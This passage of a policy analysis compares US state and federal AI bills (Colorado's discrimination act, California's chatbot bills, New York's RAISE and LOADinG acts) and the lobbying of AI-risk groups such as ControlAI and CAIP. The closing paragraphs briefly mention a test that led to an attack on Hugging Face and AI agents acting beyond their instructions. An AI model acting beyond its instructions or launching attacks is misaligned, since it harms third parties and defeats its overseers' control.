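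| California SB 243 | Make companion chatbots safer, especially for minors | Passed both houses | Newsom signed it in October 2025 | TechNet, an industry group | Protect vulnerable users |
| California AB 1064 | Keep harmful companion chatbots away from minors | Passed both houses | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | Several technology groups | Might ban chatbots for minors altogether |
| Federal Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Senate by unanimous consent; House 409–2 | Trump signed it in May 2025 | Digital rights groups | Protect victims |
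| New York Health Information Privacy Act | Restrict the use and sale of health data | Passed both houses | Hochul vetoed it in December 2025 | Business and technology groups | Broad definitions and uncertainty |
| New York LOADinG Act | Control automated decisions by state agencies | Passed both houses | Hochul signed it in December 2024 and a narrower version in February 2025 | Empire Center, a think tank | — |

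### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, worked on identical bills that other states could copy. Under the Colorado act, an employer that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to assess the system for discrimination, review it every year and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with a person reviewing the appeal where feasible. The developer would have had to document the system's risks and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system had probably discriminated against someone.

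The problem could be seen in existing algorithms. Maroney told reporters there was evidence that some algorithms treated applicants worse if their names were thought to sound Black. Zoe Lofgren had complained that SB 1047 neglected this kind of harm in favor of hypothetical ones.

Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut, a Democrat, still stopped the bill in 2024 by threatening to veto it. Newsday (2024) reported that he worried it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. He also thought AI was hard to regulate because "you don't begin to know what the potential is for AI". Sixteen organizations quoted that remark to Colorado's governor in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024).

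This argument applies the unpredictability argument to software that sorts job applications. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, made a similar point the next year in his veto message, writing that HB 2094 failed to account for the "rapidly evolving and fast-moving nature of the AI industry" (Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025)). So sponsors who did not invoke AGI still faced objections about how AI would develop.

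Youngkin also thought existing laws on discrimination and privacy protected consumers, and that the bill would be hardest on small firms without legal departments. Partisanship probably played a part, because the bill passed narrowly in a legislature that Democrats controlled. But partisanship cannot explain Lamont's threats or the reluctance of Governor Jared Polis in Colorado, since both governors and the bills' sponsors were Democrats.

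Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force. When Lamont's threat left Colorado on its own, Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, and Polis signed it "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" but welcomed the 21 months before it took effect, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025, which drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The sponsors announced a deal, but business and technology leaders opposed it, and legislators agreed only to delay the act's start from February to June 2026 (The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*). Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the original act, urged colleagues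 to vote against the delay and told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the large technology companies "do not want any liability".

In May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act's postponed start date, Polis signed a replacement, so the act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law requires documentation and disclosure when automated tools materially influence important decisions, and gives consumers some rights over the result. The House passed it 57 to 6 (PPC Land, 2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he may have been a little ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

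Something similar happened in Connecticut. In 2025, Maroney removed the term "algorithmic discrimination" from his bill and weakened a requirement for yearly impact assessments. Seven Republican senators then supported the bill, but Lamont threatened another veto, and the House speaker again declined to call a vote (CT Mirror). In 2026, Lamont signed a broader AI law, SB 5. Its rules on hiring require disclosure but no risk assessments, and it does not address algorithmic discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026). SB 5 leaves out the duty to prevent discrimination that Maroney first proposed, but it protects whistleblowers who raise concerns about frontier AI (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*), an idea from the frontier AI bills.

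The discrimination bills also won smaller majorities. Of the members who voted in the lower house, 65 percent supported Colorado's bill and 53 percent supported Virginia's, compared with 75 percent for SB 1047 in California and 89 percent for SB 53. The balance of parties accounts for some of the gap, especially in Virginia. A discrimination bill also affects many more businesses than a frontier AI bill. The 16 organizations that wrote to Polis included hospital, advertising and payments groups, and they said they represented thousands of companies in Colorado.

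Some critics wanted stronger laws. Colorado's attorney general's office feared that SB 24-205 had too few guardrails, and the state AFL-CIO testified against it, according to a Colorado General Assembly hearing record (2024). In Virginia, the privacy group EPIC was "pleased" by the veto because it thought the bill had too many loopholes (*Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation*, 2025). A bill about a widely acknowledged problem could therefore lose support both for being too strict and for being too weak, as SB 1047 had.

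### Newsom and companion chatbots

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom acted on two bills about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. He signed State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee hearings on SB 1047 and SB 53.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report on it to the state's health department. Companies must also remind minors that the chatbot is artificial, suggest breaks, and prevent it from producing sexually explicit material for them.

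The two pairs of bills contain a similar contrast. SB 1047 and AB 1064 would have required companies to withhold a product if they could not show that it was safe enough. SB 53 and SB 243 mostly require companies to write procedures, follow them and report to the state.

The stricter test would have been hard to pass, because a chatbot can produce almost any text and nobody can check every conversation in advance. The industry group CCIA (2025) also told Newsom that some children would pretend to be adults. It argued that because companies could foresee this, they would either check every user's age intrusively or stay out of California. It objected to letting private citizens sue as well.

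Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, writing that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". In his message, which the California State Assembly printed in its journal, he also acknowledged disturbing and sometimes dangerous conversations between chatbots and users, and called the interactions that the bill addressed "abhorrent".

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he contrasted it with bills about "specific, known risks". He also vetoed AB 1064, which was about such a risk. This is some of the best evidence that SB 1047's focus on future catastrophes was not decisive, because the same governor vetoed both bills and they imposed similar kinds of duty. He even used a prediction against AB 1064, arguing that children needed practice with AI because it would be "ubiquitous".

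The veto may also reflect lobbying. Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding "with Big Tech", and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" (Common Sense Media, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and another industry group had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative, and that Newsom's office had been consulted on its final amendments (*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025). Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for SB 243 because they thought the negotiations over those amendments had weakened it.

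But TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed both bills, so Newsom did not simply do what the industry asked. That year he also signed a Bauer-Kahan bill requiring tobacco-style warning labels on social media.

### A federal law on intimate images

The Take It Down Act shows how easily a bill could pass when its cause was popular and it required little of AI developers. Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium a few months later, sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Large platforms such as Meta supported it. Digital rights groups feared that platforms would delete lawful material rather than risk missing the deadline, but only two House members voted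 no.

The Kids Online Safety Act, which stalled in the House in 2024, had an equally popular cause but would have imposed broader duties on platforms.

### Hochul's other decisions

The health privacy bill that Hochul vetoed on December 19, 2025, would have restricted what companies could do with data from sources such as health apps and fitness trackers. It would also have strengthened privacy for people seeking abortions, and Hochul had campaigned on abortion rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). Violations could have cost a company up to 20 percent of its yearly revenue from New York consumers, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2025).

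Tech:NYC, which had also sought a milder RAISE Act, was among the groups that asked for a veto of New York's health information privacy bill (Bloomberg Law's *NY Business Groups Lobby for Veto of Health Data Privacy Bill* (2025)). In her veto memo, Hochul objected that the bill's definitions and scope were "broad, creating potentially significant uncertainty" (Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*). She had nearly the same complaint about the RAISE Act, which was about disasters rather than fitness trackers, but she agreed to sign it in a weaker form.

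The LOADinG Act is a test of whether a governor would accept strict duties that fell on state agencies instead of technology companies. The version Hochul signed in December 2024 required agencies to ensure meaningful human review of certain automated decisions and to assess their effects. Two months later she signed an amendment that removed both requirements, according to Byte Back. Agencies instead have to publish lists of the automated tools they use for employment decisions, and the state has to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

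The protection that the amendment kept, a ban on using AI to displace state employees, was the one with an organized group behind it. The Empire Center had criticized the original act as a gift to public employee unions that "wasn't about protecting New York from self-aware computers trying to wipe out humanity". Hochul's own agencies would have had to do the reviews and assessments, so she had a reason to drop them even without pressure from industry.

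Legislators tried again in 2025 with a bill requiring government agencies to conduct impact assessments. Hochul signed it on the same day as RAISE (LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025)). A companion bill then proposed to repeal parts of it.

### Did speculation about the future sink SB 1047?

Bills about documented harms did no better with governors than frontier AI bills, which suggests that Newsom did not veto SB 1047 only because its risks were speculative. Six of the state bills in the table reached a governor. Governors vetoed three of them, and legislators later removed the main duties from two more, in Colorado and New York. The sixth, SB 243, had already lost the support of several child safety groups. Governors vetoed one of the three frontier AI bills and signed the other two, which were weaker.

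These eight bills are well known partly because people fought over them, so these numbers are not reliable rates for AI bills in general. The veto rate of one in two is far above Newsom's 18 percent across all subjects, but many AI bills pass quietly, as California's SB 942 on AI-generated content did in 2024. A different choice of eight bills could make present-day arguments look much more successful.

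Newsom's four decisions can be compared more closely because the governor and state are the same. He vetoed the two bills that could have kept a product off the market and signed the two that mainly required procedures and reports. Each pair had one bill about catastrophe and one about children, so his decisions tracked how strict the requirements were rather than the subject of the bill.

Still, four bills are very few. If Newsom had vetoed two at random, he would have had a one in six chance of picking both strict ones. It is also easier to call a bill strict once someone has vetoed it. And because companies fought the strict bills hardest, it is impossible to tell from these cases how much the vetoes reflected Newsom's own concern about costs and how much they reflected the influence of the companies that would have paid them.

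SB 1047 may also have been hurt by the perception that the harms it addressed were speculative, though this was not the main problem. Lamont, Youngkin and Hochul complained about burdens, patchworks and vague definitions, but none of them is on record calling discrimination or the misuse of health data hypothetical. Opponents of SB 1047 could make the same complaints and also call its harms hypothetical. California's governor was undecided less than two weeks before his veto, so the extra argument could have mattered.

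Colorado is the best evidence that arguments about present-day harms can win approval for demanding rules. Governor Polis signed a law that required companies to look for discrimination and prevent it, while no governor signed a frontier AI bill with a release ban. But the law's duties would not begin for 21 months, and Polis asked for changes in the letter announcing his signature.

A popular cause did not guarantee that a bill would become law. California's attorney general and parents whose children had died supported AB 1064, a child safety bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Child safety arguments were more effective against the federal moratorium, because advocates were defending laws that states had already passed and did not have to persuade anyone to accept new duties.

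Some bills that did not rest on AGI also imposed strict new duties. Connecticut's SB 5 bars companies from offering minors chatbots capable of sexually explicit interactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). Newsom had rejected a similar restriction seven months earlier, as part of a broader measure. Lamont, who had blocked the discrimination bill two years in a row, signed SB 5.

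## What advocates and experiments say about persuading legislators

Arguing about a different subject would probably not have saved SB 1047, but advocates may still have found that some arguments worked better than others. Several groups that briefed lawmakers on extinction or loss of control have published what they learned. They wrote mostly for donors and fellow campaigners, which gave them a reason to make the work look promising, so their admissions of failure are more convincing than their reports of success.

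### Briefing British lawmakers on extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts among UK lawmakers when it began emailing them in December 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its policy advisors, describes meetings with members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures up to mid-May 2025. About one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, though people had warned ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would back a campaign worded so strongly.

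García Martínez found that telling lawmakers "AI poses an extinction risk" led them to ask "How so?", which an advisor from a small organization had little authority to answer. Lawmakers responded better when handed the 2023 extinction statement, where they could read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. Some lawmakers suspected the executives of hyping their products. The answer was that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

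It was harder to convince lawmakers that AI would soon be far more capable. García Martínez lists "not feeling the AGI" among the main obstacles. At least four in five of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, and one staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez advises campaigners to replace words like "AGI" with plain explanations and to compare AI with bridges and medicines, which have to be shown to be safe before the public uses them. This comparison does not depend on AGI being near.

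The campaign's figures had improved by May 5, 2026, when 125 lawmakers had signed its statement and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Nearly half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and it acknowledges the conflict of interest. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a similar rate and ends with an appeal to donors.

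The rise from a third to a half could mean that the pitch got better, that AI had become more impressive, or that signing felt safer once a hundred colleagues had done it. Booth (2025) reported in the *Guardian* that by December 2025 the supporters included a former AI minister and a former defence secretary. Neither rate applies to lawmakers in general, because those who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

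### 406 meetings in Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to be similarly direct in Washington. In introducing itself to potential supporters, it called for licenses for advanced AI, strict liability for extreme harms, and a federal authority that could shut down frontier development in an emergency. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 congressional meetings.

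He reported that talking to staffers about a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Mandatory audits got a better reception, including invitations to return and meet more senior staff. In April 2025, CAIP revised its model bill to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, hoping to appeal to Republicans.

Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or keeping its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed a historically unproductive Congress, which is consistent with the failure of privacy and child safety bills in the same years. He did not name the offices because that would have breached Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

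Green-Lowe also thought that advocates had missed an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete policy nor a lobbying network. This would explain why the hearings led to so little. But the failure of the Kids Online Safety Act suggests that a finished bill might not have helped much. Green-Lowe also stood to benefit from his explanation, since the remedy was to fund groups like his.

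His plan did not assume that Congress would act by any particular date. He wanted members to become comfortable with CAIP's proposals, so that a solution would be ready if public pressure or a disaster made them want one. That is a sensible way to lobby Congress, since outsiders don't control its schedule, but someone who expects AGI within two years can't count on having time for it. CAIP closed after two years for lack of money, as its *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced.

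At least two members of Congress have since backed the policy that had ended CAIP's meetings. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). However, sponsoring a bill takes far less support than passing one.

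### Other groups and what they asked for

PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, has worked mainly through volunteers. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, an MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare it. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament, described in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Brando Benifei, a legislator who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, told campaigners that the Act's Code of Practice could be extended to cover AI that companies use internally.

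The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has asked for the most far-reaching measures. Its head, Malo Bourgon, predicted a loss of control over AI to Chuck Schumer's forum in 2023. MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a way to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would halt dangerous advances in AI but keep using today's safe applications.

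Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has worked on a wider range of issues. Its *Success Stories* places the group "at the center" of the campaign for the Take It Down Act, alongside survivors and child safety advocates. ARI may have helped, but the act had such wide support that it would probably have become law anyway.

| Group | What it asked for | Contact with lawmakers | What followed | The group's interest |
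|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, in the UK | Binding rules for the most powerful AI, then a ban on superintelligence | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 signatures, two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment | Was seeking donations |
| CAIP | Licensing, then mandatory audits | 406 meetings in about two years | Edits to three bills that did not pass | Needed money within 30 days |
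| PauseAI | A pause in advanced AI development | Help with a UK debate; a conference in the European Parliament | Volunteers met their own members of the European Parliament | UK branch had funding only until mid-2026 |
| MIRI | An international halt on the way to superintelligence | Statement to Schumer's forum in 2023 | No agreement | Was promoting its own proposal |
| ARI | Action on AI-generated sexual images, among other issues | Worked with both parties | Take It Down Act became law | Was describing its own successes |
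| Encode and Economic Security California | SB 1047, then SB 53 | Sponsored both bills | A veto, then a signature | Sponsors of both bills |

The groups that asked for less, or worked on causes that were already popular, have seen more laws passed. This doesn't mean that they argued better, because a request for a published safety plan would probably have succeeded more often than a request for a global halt even if the same person had made both with the same arguments.

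### A popular front or smaller bills

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". This bill would combine SB 1047 with rules that unions, actors and critics of disinformation wanted. Wiblin's question became the standard statement of the case for a broad alliance.

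Astral Codex Ten quotes a reply from Dean Ball, the skeptic of AI regulation who had helped word the joint poll on SB 1047. Ball conceded that the alliance might work, since the public was wary of AI and politicians were eager to regulate it. But he objected to what it would do to the AI safety movement, which he considered pro-science and generally friendly to technology. More than a hundred actors had joined the campaign for SB 1047, and Ball thought many of them simply disliked AI. Some even dismissed the risk of catastrophe. Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces and working with its critics on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

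Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more open to allies on the left. He had expected socialists to reject any alliance, but found their magazines covered SB 1047 fairly. He thought the fight over the bill had shown socialists that people worried about extinction would oppose technology companies, which many on the left had doubted.

Later campaigns used a mix of these approaches. SB 53 included transparency and whistleblower protection, two of the three measures Ball had named, and it included the third, audits, until September. It also kept the public computing cluster that Economic Security California wanted, so it was not purely technocratic. The campaign against the federal moratorium was a popular front that included unions, churches, parents and musicians. In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act tried to defend a narrow bill with help from a broader alliance, including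 bereaved parents, but still lost the release ban. Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 is the closest to Wiblin's omnibus, combining whistleblower protection at frontier AI companies with rules on hiring and chatbots.

The broad alliance was most useful for blocking a bill. Its members could oppose the moratorium for unrelated reasons, but to pass a law they would have had to agree on its contents, and each new demand would have brought in another industry to fight it. Colorado's discrimination law shows how many opponents a wide-ranging bill can attract. Ball's worry about the movement's character is harder to test, but it looks reasonable given that Shakeel Hashim considered the moratorium's defeat more a victory for the technology industry's opponents than for AI safety.

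Adam Thierer, an opponent of the alliance that defeated the moratorium, attributes the defeat to hostility toward large technology companies, which suggests the same conclusion. If he is right, the alliance worked because its members disliked the same companies, and they did not need to share a view about AGI.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the two sides of the SB 1047 debate mostly wanted the same things but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. They wanted opponents to state their views on likelihood and imminence, and supporters to say how far they would restrict AI to prevent those harms. They also thought SB 1047's supporters had created problems for themselves by using unfamiliar legal terms and penalties for perjury that the bill did not need. Wiener followed much of the drafting advice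 in SB 53. Neither he nor Newsom publicly discussed how imminent the harms were.

### Experiments on messages

None of these groups randomly assigned lawmakers to hear different pitches, so their accounts cannot separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who made it, who agreed to listen and what was in the news. Researchers have run experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the argument.

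For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email 7,355 US state legislators. Some legislators received a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received a basic message about the think tank. The researchers measured engagement, such as whether a legislator's office clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information both drew more engagement than the control message, and stories drew about as much as expert information, even on a technical subject.

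This fits García Martínez's advice to give lawmakers something they can remember and repeat. It may also help explain why advocates for children and musicians were so effective against the moratorium, since they could tell true stories about particular people. Someone warning about AGI can only describe what might happen, as *AI 2027* does. The emails went out before ChatGPT existed and did not test a story about the future.

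In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

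The experiments suggest that a voter can share Zoe Lofgren's concern about present harms and still worry about catastrophe. But committee time and political favors are limited, so the experiments do not show that a legislature can deal with both at once.

Neither study set out to test whether giving a date for AGI makes anyone more willing to regulate. That would be hard to test well with legislators. Suppose researchers briefed all 100 members of a chamber, gave half of them a forecast of AGI by 2027, and then compared the two groups' votes on a bill that split the chamber evenly. Even if the forecast had no effect, support for the bill would differ between the groups by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time, by chance. The members would also talk to each other before voting.

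Polls are easier to run, but their results are also easier to skew. ControlAI and the polling company YouGov found that 87 percent of people in the UK would require developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and García Martínez found such figures useful in meetings. But the rival polls on SB 1047 showed how much the wording affects the results, and few people vote based on AI policy.

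### Why a signature is not a vote

Lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement agreed that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agreed that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", while specialized AI brings benefits, and that the UK should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

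The first of these is a report of what other people have said, and the last is a request that the government keep a promise. Only the middle one commits the signer to a view about advanced AI, and none includes a date. A lawmaker could sign without believing that superintelligence is near or that it would kill everyone. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the argument about catastrophic risk has become respectable in Westminster, but almost no evidence of how lawmakers there view the argument that AGI is near.

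Signers also don't have to weigh AI safety against other priorities, whereas voting on a bill may mean defying party leaders, upsetting a local employer or accepting a clause the member dislikes. García Martínez warned other advocates that politicians are usually polite and that only actions, such as introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event, show real interest. Even supporters can be cautious in public. The peer who opened a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026 stressed, "I am no Luddite", according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

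Legislators who sign a statement on AI risk may still not support strict regulation. According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. In 2023 he called himself "freaked out" by frontier AI and wanted regulation. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it. The article credits a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta with softening the rhetoric of key lawmakers. Lieu may also have changed his mind after studying the subject, which his new role required.

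The number of legislators who sign also matters. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 47 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, or 7 percent, had signed. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a climate law that eventually got 412 members of the Commons, or 64 percent, to sign a parliamentary motion. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. lgonza points out that signing such a motion is an even smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. But ministers could see from the 412 signatures, and from letters sent by about 200,000 people, that a bill would pass easily and that voters wanted it.

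Ministers decide most of what becomes law in Britain, but ControlAI rarely met them. Government records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Most of ControlAI's meetings were with lawmakers outside the government. Even so, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI, "particularly Artificial General Intelligence", would be catastrophic. In December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers were still asking for binding rules.

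The campaign then moved from statements to legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without its support the ban was unlikely to become law, but ministers were open to narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

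A narrower measure followed in October. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government was considering how the cybersecurity bill could protect against loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a clause that month to let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

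This is the best evidence so far that briefing lawmakers about extinction can affect a law. Seven months earlier, ControlAI's supporters had asked for emergency powers over AI in the same bill, and they had made the subject familiar to many of the members who would vote on it. But the government also had newer reasons to act. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in the United States, Josh Hawley was questioning OpenAI about a test that had led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayan's statement cited deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and AI agents that might act beyond their instructions, but gave no date for AGI.
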